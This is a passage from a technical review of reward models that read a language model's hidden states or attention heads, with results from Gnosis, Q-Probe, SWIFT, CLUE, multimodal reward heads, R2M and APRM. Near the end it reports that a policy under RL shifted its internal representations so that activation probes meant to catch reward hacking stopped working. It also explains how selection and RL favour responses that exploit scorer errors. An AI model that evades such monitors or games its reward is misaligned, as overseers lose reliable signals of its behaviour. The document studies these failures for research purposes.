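A head at the last token may give little weight to a mistake in the middle of a long response. One alternative is to use every token. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) presents Gnosis, a network with about 5 million parameters that predicts whether a frozen model's answer is correct. Its inputs are the frozen model's last-layer hidden states for the whole prompt and answer, and the attention weights of many heads.

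Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with a small network that reads only the hidden state at the final answer token. The table gives AUROC for answers by Qwen3 1.7B. AUROC measures how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones (guessing gives 0.5). MMLU-Pro is a set of questions on academic subjects.

| Features | Competition maths | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
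| Hidden states at all tokens | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention weights at all tokens | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both (Gnosis) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that correctness depends on the whole course of an answer, not just its final token. The gap between using all tokens and using only the last is large, but part of it may come from the classifier. When they replaced their network for hidden states with a simple average over tokens followed by a small network, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.82. This test apparently used competition maths, where the final token alone gave 0.86. So averaging over the response may be worse than using the last token, and the benefit of using all tokens seems to require a network that learns which ones matter.

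Training a network like Gnosis takes many labels. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it on up to about 68,000 answers, which they labelled automatically by comparing them with known solutions. A developer with 130 human preferences couldn't train such a network reliably.

The experiment also differs from head-based scoring because no evaluation question follows the answer. Moving evidence of a mistake to the last token does little to help the model predict what comes after an answer, but it does help the model respond to a question such as "Is this response correct?" The final prompt token may therefore contain information that the final answer token doesn't, though Ghasemabadi and Niu did not test this. A compromise that takes little extra compute would be to average head activations over all the tokens of the evaluation question, each of which can attend to the entire response.

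### Activations or attention weights?

Gnosis receives the attention weights $a_{ij}$ of individual heads, but not the heads' activations, which also depend on the value vectors that the weights average. Activations can therefore differ even when the weights are the same. For example, if a head gives all its weight to the city in "The capital is Sydney" and in "The capital is Canberra", only its activations distinguish the two sentences.

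This may explain the results on TriviaQA, where attention weights did much worse than hidden states and added nothing to them. On long mathematical solutions, where a model may lose track of an earlier step, attention weights did as well as hidden states, and combining the two did better than either alone. Attention weights also take far more memory than hidden states. For a 12,000-token sequence, one head's full table of weights has 144 million entries, half of them zero because of the causal mask. Gnosis shrinks each table to 256 by 256 before using it.

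When Ghasemabadi and Niu removed the part of the network that mixes information between heads and layers, AUROC from attention weights fell from 0.92 to 0.84. When they removed the labels that identify each head and its layer, AUROC fell to 0.90. Heads were therefore more informative in combination than one at a time. SAV could miss such combinations because each head votes separately, although a linear probe on all heads could use some of them. The result is for attention weights and may not hold for activations.

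The choice of layers had a large effect too. Using one layer in five gave 0.92, and using all of them gave 0.91, but using only the first and last gave 0.64.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is another way to divide up the residual stream. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

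$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

The numbers $f_i$, called features, are mostly zero. Researchers often find that a feature is active on texts that share a recognisable trait, such as apologies or lists. If a linear probe $w$ scores the vector $h$, each feature contributes $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the score. A developer could look for features that represent length or flattery and leave them out of the score. This is harder with a head whose 128 numbers mix several properties.

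Training an autoencoder requires compute but no labels. *reward-lens* estimates that it takes 8 to 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor for a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. It includes the tools for this analysis but reports no results from it, and does not establish whether a small number of features accounts for most of the reward.

The autoencoder computes its features from $h$, so they can't add information, and they lose whatever it fails to reconstruct. Any advantage would have to come from easier inspection or from needing fewer labels. The second is doubtful if the developer selects features by accuracy. If a dictionary had 65,536 features and each gave random answers on 40 examples, about 73 would reach 75% accuracy by luck, compared with about one of 784 heads. Many features are active too rarely to reach that accuracy by luck, but selecting features with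 a few dozen labels is still risky.

### Hidden states or token probabilities?

SAV computes its score from activations, while the Activation RM uses the probability of a token. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that might seem to differ in the same way. An explicit reward model is the standard kind, with a reward head. An implicit one uses the probability that the model assigns to the response itself, relative to a reference model:

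$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version and $\beta$ is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained all the weights, rather than just a small scorer on a frozen model. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

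| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

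The explicit models did better when the test responses expressed similar content in different words. Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step changes the reward of a new response. If the hidden states stay fixed, the change for an explicit model is

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\; h_{\bar x, \bar y} \cdot \left(h_{x, y_c} - h_{x, y_r}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number. The new response's reward rises if its hidden state lies closer in direction to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. If two responses mean the same thing and the model gives them similar hidden states, training on one also raises the reward of the other, even if they have no words in common.

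The corresponding formula for an implicit model also depends on whether the two responses contain the same tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. In a simple test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer agreement to disagreement, then tested them on paraphrased responses. Explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

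They also tested another explanation, that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. The implicit model recognised 99.3% of new cases but never produced a correct cycle, so learning to recognise cycles did not require learning to produce them.

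These results support reading hidden states, and the formula also applies closely to SAV's centroids. Starting from $w = 0$, one training step on a set of pairs gives a probe proportional to the difference between the centroids, which is the average chosen activation minus the average rejected one. A head-based scorer should therefore generalise to new wordings if the selected heads respond more to meaning than to wording. The experiments don't show that heads do this, because they used last-layer hidden states and trained the whole model.

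They don't count against the Activation RM, because its reward is the probability of the verdict, not of the response. "Yes" is the same token for every response the model judges, so its probability depends on the response only through the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Razin and colleagues also trained reward models that use the probability of "Yes", and found that their main conclusions about explicit models also held for these. Unlike those models, the Activation RM does not train the weights that produce the probability.

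After training on chat, however, explicit models were about ten points less accurate than implicit ones on mathematics and code. A scorer with a linear head can also still learn surface cues, because hidden states represent length and tone as well as meaning.

### A direct comparison

None of these studies fits a scorer to the outputs of individual attention heads. Maiya et al., Girrbach et al. and Razin et al. use the residual stream, Ghasemabadi and Niu use attention weights, and *reward-lens* measures the attention in each layer as a whole. Chai et al. did test head activations on preference data, but didn't compare them with a residual-stream probe. Comparing accuracies across the studies wouldn't answer the question either, because the models, prompts and numbers of labels differ.

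A fair comparison would run one frozen model once on a set of evaluation prompts and save every feature listed in the table. Every scorer except SAV and the token probability would use the same linear probe, with the features compressed to the same number of dimensions using unlabelled prompts.

| Features | Purpose |
|---|---|
| SAV with 20 heads | The method as published |
| All head activations at the last token | Tests whether selecting heads helps |
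| Attention output of each layer, with its heads summed | Tests whether keeping heads separate helps |
| Feed-forward output of each layer | Tests what a scorer loses by using only heads |
| Residual stream of each layer | The main alternative |
| Residual stream averaged over the response | Tests the choice of token |
| Probability of "Yes", with a fitted threshold | Tests whether the scorer needs internal states at all |

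The number of labels should range from 20 to 5,000, with at least 20 random draws at each size. If heads outperform the other features with 40 labels but do worse with 5,000, their advantage with few labels probably comes from their small dimension. The developer should choose heads, layers and penalties using only the labelled examples in each draw. Otherwise the features with the most candidates would have an unfair advantage.

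The test pairs should come from datasets where length is a poor guide to the label, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, Chatbot Arena and the length-balanced part of LLMBar. Each scorer should also be tested on a dataset it wasn't fitted to, and the results should include a length-only rule and a run with shuffled labels. If two scorers disagree on a fifth of 2,000 test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of one percentage point. The test could then detect a gap of two or three points, and the gap between a good set of heads and the residual stream may be no larger than that.

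## Do the scores hold up when they select or train responses?

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a scorer correctly ranks two responses picked by a benchmark's designers. In practice, best-of-N sampling uses the scores to keep the best of N responses to a prompt, and reinforcement learning uses them as the reward. Both procedures favour responses that the scorer overrates, and a benchmark may contain few such responses.

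Chai and colleagues' results on RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and PreferenceHack all use fixed pairs, so they don't show how well SAV or an Activation RM would work when selecting responses or training a model. The closest evidence comes from scorers that use whole hidden states instead of individual heads.

### Why selection magnifies errors

Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. Then the pairwise accuracy on random pairs, and the expected quality of the best of $N$ responses, are

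$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho\, m_N$$

where quality is in standard deviations above the average response and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables (1.77 for 16). A scorer with 77% pairwise accuracy has $\rho \approx 0.75$. With 16 candidates it picks a response 1.32 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. It also overrates the response it picks by about 1.03 standard deviations, although its average error over all responses is zero.

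Under these assumptions, adding candidates always helps, but rare, large scoring errors can make it harmful. Suppose 1% of the model's responses contain a trick that makes them bad but earns them the top score, and the scorer ranks all other responses correctly. The scorer still ranks 98% of random pairs correctly, but the developer gets a bad response for 15% of prompts with 16 candidates and 47% with 64.

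Best-of-N sampling can make any given response at most $N$ times as likely, which limits the damage from responses that exploit the scores. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so once the model finds such a response, training can make it the usual one unless a penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, were early to use a small probe this way. They fit a linear function $Q$ to the hidden state for a prompt and its completion, leaving the language model frozen. At test time the model writes $k$ completions, and the method picks completion $i$ with probability

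$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(Q_i/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(Q_j/\beta)}$$

As $k$ grows, a completion's overall probability approaches its original probability times $\exp(Q/\beta)$, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model has the same target distribution. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for programming problems, a completion whose probe score is 0.3 too high becomes about 20 times as likely relative to the others.

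For the programming test, Li, Jelassi and colleagues used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. They used unit tests to label Code-LLaMA-7B's completions for 464 training problems. On the test problems, a single random sample was correct 29% of the time, and the model's most probable answer was correct 38% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 48 samples gave 38%, 40% or 46%, depending on how it had been trained. A reward model fine-tuned with LoRA, also choosing among 48 samples, reached 34%. A perfect selector would have reached 76%.

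The two weaker probes were trained on each completion separately, with squared error or cross-entropy, and their results got slightly worse as $k$ increased. The best probe was trained by comparing completions of the same problem, and its results kept improving. Li, Jelassi and colleagues found that the weaker probes had partly learned which problems were hard, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same problem. SAV's centroids could have the same flaw when the good and bad examples answer different requests.

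The method also helped with human preferences, though with many more labels. A probe trained on 40,067 pairs chose among 48 responses from LLaMA-7B, and GPT-4 compared each choice with the response people had preferred. The probe raised the win rate from 37.9% to 50.1%, with most of the improvement coming from the first five candidates.

SWIFT, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced, reads every token of the answer instead of one position. For each token $t$ it joins the hidden states of all layers and computes two linear functions of them, a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted average

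$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

This takes fewer than about 300,000 trained parameters but many labels. It uses 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers to each question marked right or wrong against the known solution. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 test questions for some of the scorers Guo and colleagues compared. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains primary-school word problems.

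| Scorer | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 48.8 | 50.8 | 49.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 77.2 | 81.8 | 85.2 |
| Eurus, 7B, fine-tuned on the same data | 51.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 79.2 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
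| SWIFT | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |

Selecting answers with a scorer that suits the model poorly can be worse than choosing at random. On GSM8K, using Math-Shepherd to choose the best of 64 answers was almost ten points worse than taking one at random, even though its training data had included GSM8K.

SWIFT had the advantage of training on answers from the same model whose answers it later scored. The fine-tuned Eurus model had that advantage too, so it is the fairest comparison. Averaged over three answering models and all three values of N, SWIFT led fine-tuned Eurus by 57.5% to 51.1% on MATH, but only by 89.0% to 88.4% on GSM8K.

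The method most similar to SAV is CLUE, introduced in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026). CLUE subtracts the hidden state at the start of a model's written reasoning from the one at the end, then checks whether the difference is closer to the centroid for correct solutions or the one for incorrect solutions. Like SAV, it uses no gradient training. On the AIME 24 mathematics competition, a majority vote over 64 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 56.7% of the time. Restricting the vote to the 16 solutions CLUE ranked highest raised this to 70.0%.

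AIME 24 has only 30 problems, so these figures correspond to 17 and 21 correct answers. Even if CLUE solved every problem that the plain vote solved, plus four more, chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight. Liang and colleagues also report improvements on AIME 25 and on two broader sets of questions, which makes the result more credible.

Nearly all of these tests use tasks with a checkable answer, where responses can be labelled automatically and the scorer only has to recognise correctness. Only *Q-Probe* hints at how well the scores work with small datasets. Its best probe still reached about 40% on MBPP with 50 labelled problems.

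### A scorer trained on altered captions

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, compared benchmark accuracy with usefulness in selection more thoroughly than the other studies did. Their scorer is a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-VL model, which accepts images and text. It averages the hidden states of one layer $\ell$ over the tokens of the response $y$:

$$r = w \cdot \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t \in y} h^{(\ell)}_t$$

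For the 2-billion-parameter model, training changes only the 2,048 numbers in $w$. The training pairs need no human preference labels. The preferred response is a human-written image caption, and the rejected one is usually a damaged copy, for example with a colour changed, the sentences shuffled, or the ending taken from another caption.

Li, Fan and colleagues used labelled data only to choose the layer. They chose it on Multimodal RewardBench, leaving out the safety and visual-question splits. With the 4B model, the sixth layer from the top scored 63.3%, 5.8 points above the last layer's 57.5%. Because they picked the layer on that benchmark, other data give a better idea of its benefit. On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs about images, the same layer beat the last layer by 2.1 points. With GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, the middle layer beat the last by 6.4 points on the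 whole of Multimodal RewardBench and by 0.4 on VL-RewardBench. The last layer did worse in all four comparisons, but a gain of six points is probably too much to expect on a new task.

The largest head, on the 32B model, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with GPT-4o's published score of 65.8%. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the head scored 59.9%, while the same 32B model scored 64.6% when asked for a written verdict.

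On the pairs whose preferred answer is always "unclear", the 2B head was right 99.8% of the time and the 8B head 18.7% of the time, after the same kind of training. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute this difference to length, because the 2B head's scores on these pairs fell as responses got longer, while the 8B head's scores rose. This split alone put the 2B head ahead of the 8B head in overall accuracy.

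### Equal accuracy, different choices

The head's training objective explains how two scorers can tie on a benchmark and still disagree elsewhere. Let $d$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected response in a training pair. With an ordinary L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best weights satisfy

$$w = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta\, w \cdot d)\; d\right]$$

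where $\beta$ is a constant that scales the scores in the loss. The weights are an average of the difference vectors, in which a pair counts more if the head is likely to get it wrong. Different training pairs therefore give a different direction. A benchmark records only whether $w \cdot d$ is positive for its own pairs, and many directions give the same answers there.

To test this, Li, Fan and colleagues trained two heads on separate parts of the same collection of altered captions. They sorted the pairs by how much the alteration reduced the match between text and image, as measured by the model CLIP. The first head learned from the pairs with the largest reduction and the second from the pairs with the smallest. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3%, respectively, on Multimodal RewardBench, and 72.0% and 78.4% on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench. The second head scored 6.6 points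 lower than the first on reasoning.

It is less clear how the two training sets differed. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of all pairs the change came after that point. So the sorting may have separated early changes from late ones as much as it separated visible errors from subtle ones. Either way, the benchmark did not show the difference between the heads.

Benchmark accuracy also did not predict which head would choose better. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were right on 500 hard questions about images. For each question, the selector chose from 16 answers generated by either the 2B or the 8B model.

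| Selector | Answers by 2B model | Answers by 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Highest probability under the 2B model | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B head | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect selector | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The 8B head scores more than five points higher than the 2B head on the Multimodal RewardBench categories used to choose the layer, but the 2B head was better at selecting among the 8B model's answers. Both heads clearly beat the majority vote in that test, because the 8B model often repeated the same wrong answer. However, choosing the answer to which an untrained model gave the highest probability worked about as well as the 2B head. On two standard question sets, where agreement was a good sign of correctness, the majority vote beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

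The heads did not help select better image captions. Averaged over four tests, 37% of the model's most probable captions mentioned an object missing from the image, compared with 39% of captions picked at random from 16 candidates and 40% of those picked by the 8B head. A perfect selector would have lowered the share to 8%.

Li, Fan and colleagues explain this failure with a further test, in which they added slightly damaged copies of captions to each pool of candidates. Every scorer ranked the original above its damaged copy at least 93% of the time. However, the gap between the two scores (0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations) was small compared with the spread among the 16 real captions, so other properties determined which caption scored highest. A scorer can therefore rank more than 90% of pairs correctly and still be useless for selection if the captions in each pair differ in only one way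 but the real candidates differ in many.

The worst head was trained to prefer captions written by people over captions the model wrote for the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and in all four caption tests the captions it chose contained more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones. It had learned to recognise human authorship, which doesn't help when a model wrote every candidate. A scorer fitted to PreferenceHack could fail in the same way.

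### Retraining on the model's own errors

If benchmark pairs and damaged captions differ too much from real candidates, the developer can train on the candidates instead. Li, Fan and colleagues used automatic checks to mark the sampled answers and captions as right or wrong, and formed 3,462 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response to the same prompt. The retrained 2B head lowered the share of captions with hallucinated objects by 5.1 percentage points compared with the model's most probable caption (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1).

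The training pairs came from the same pools of candidates as the test, which could inflate this result. A head trained without pairs from one of the two caption sets lowered the share by 4.1 points on that set (1.1 to 6.9), so most of the benefit carried over. That reduction is about a seventh of what a perfect selector would achieve. The same check labelled the captions and measured success in the test, so the improvement is in avoiding absent objects rather than in caption quality generally.

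Retraining the head lowered its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 67.9% to 61.5%. The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract's claim of lower scores "on every reward benchmark". On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the retrained head scored 53.9%, slightly above the old head's 53.3%. With the 4B model, continuing from the old head instead of starting afresh raised VL-RewardBench accuracy by a point. The drop probably depends on what the new pairs cover, and 70% of them concerned whether answers to questions were correct.

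The same approach worked for choosing generated images with one of two heads. On 160 difficult prompts, a random choice among 12 images passed an automatic check 76.5% of the time. Choosing with a head trained on captions lowered the pass rate by 6.5 points, while choosing with an 8B head trained on checked images raised it by 5.4 points.

Training the model on the scorer's choices is a harder test, and the scorer added little. Li, Fan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Before training, 44.6% of the 2B model's captions contained a hallucinated object. Training on pairs ranked by the 8B head lowered this to 39.0%, compared with 41.2% for randomly ordered pairs. The head's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which gives the model fewer chances to hallucinate an object. Hallucinations fell from 8.3%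 of all objects mentioned to 7.9% with the head's pairs and 8.2% with random ones.

### Internal states as a reward in reinforcement learning

Two methods from 2026 use hidden states during reinforcement learning. Both take these states from the policy, the model being trained, and keep updating the scorer.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called R2M. It starts from a conventional 8B reward model and adds a small attention module that takes the policy's last-layer hidden states for each response as input. After every round of training, R2M updates this module and the reward head but leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. The updates need no new human labels, because R2M treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as better than the lowest-scoring one.

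The table gives length-corrected win rates for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chat responses.

| Reward during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% |
| Policy's hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% |
| Random noise in place of the hidden states | 25.4% |
| Updates to the reward head only | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

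The comparison with noise suggests that the policy's hidden states carry information the reward model can use. Without updates, adding them lowered the win rate in a summarisation task from 75.3% with the frozen reward model to 50.6%. This drop doesn't measure drift, because the attention module had never learned to use hidden states.

The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs was initially 72.3%. It fell to about 69% when Huang, Xia and colleagues attached the untrained module, then rose to 77.4% and 78.6% in two training runs. This is a surprisingly large improvement for a reward model learning from its own rankings. These were again fixed pairs, so the win rates are better evidence that the scores stayed useful to the policy.

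The Attention Process Reward Model (APRM) scores a model's reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, feed the policy's last-layer hidden states and its attention weights, averaged over heads and several layers, to a network with about 46 million parameters. They first train this network to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. During reinforcement learning, its score $s_i$ for solution $i$ then supplements the reward for a correct answer:

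$$A_i = A_i^{\text{answer}} + \beta\,(s_i - \bar s)$$

Here $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages the solution, $A_i^{\text{answer}}$ is the part that depends on whether the answer is right, and $\bar s$ is the average score for the same problem. The second term applies only to problems on which the policy gave both right and wrong answers, so the answer check remains the main reward. This limits what the policy could gain by exploiting the network.

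With GRPO, a common training algorithm, APRM raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 52.6% to 56.0% for a 1.7B model and from 61.7% to 65.1% for a 4B model, averaged over four benchmarks. About half of each gain comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. Average accuracy over the eight attempts rose by 1.4 points for the 1.7B model and 0.2 points for the 4B model. These effects are small and each comes from a single comparison, although APRM also improved results for most of the other algorithms and models in the paper.

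Han and colleagues periodically retrain the network on the policy's latest solutions, because the policy's attention patterns change as it learns. They report no run without this step, so its contribution is unknown.

### Frozen scorers and drifting features

Whether a scorer needs such updates depends on which model's activations it reads. If it reads a separate, frozen model, a given response always produces the same activations and the same score, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. It may still find text that the scorer overrates. In one experiment, Li, Jelassi and colleagues used this arrangement to choose among GPT-3.5's programs with a probe on CodeLlama's hidden states, and raised accuracy from 65% to 69%.

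If the scorer uses the policy's own activations as features, every training step can change those features. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights, so SWIFT can reuse the hidden states the model already computes while generating its answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the stored centroids were computed from an earlier version of the model.

The two-dimensional head used earlier to explain SAV shows the effect. Its centroids were (4, 2) for good responses and (0, 3) for bad ones. A response with activation (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 1.00 to the good centroid and 0.45 to the bad one. Suppose training shifts all of this head's activations by (−1.5, 1). The same response now has activation (0.5, 2), with similarities of 0.65 and 0.97, so the head classifies it as bad. If the developer runs the labelled examples through the new model, the centroids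 move to (2.5, 3) and (−1.5, 4). The similarities become 0.90 and 0.82, and the head classifies the response as good again.

This shift would not change a linear probe's rankings, because adding the same vector to every activation changes all scores by the same amount. The probe would fail if training moved the activations of different responses in different directions. In an Activation RM, the stored averages stay the same while the layers that receive them change, so the averages and the choice of heads may not suit the new model.

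Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that probes on a policy's activations did not stay accurate when their output served as a penalty in training, because the policy's internal representations shifted in ways that evaded them. This happened even though reinforcement learning normally uses the score only as a number attached to a finished response, so it doesn't directly push the activations towards values that the probe scores highly.

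The simplest protection is to keep a frozen copy of the original model for scoring, which takes memory for a second model and one extra run per response. Refreshing the scorer avoids the second copy, and for SAV each refresh takes only about 40 runs of the model. An Activation RM would need new averages and perhaps a new search for heads, which takes hundreds of steps.

Refreshing the scorer on the old labelled examples corrects its features, but those examples are still the original model's responses, and the policy may by then be writing quite different ones. The scorer therefore also needs labels on the policy's current responses. An automatic check can supply these for mathematics or code, but for qualities such as helpfulness, someone has to read and label new responses throughout training, so the scorer no longer needs only a few dozen labels.
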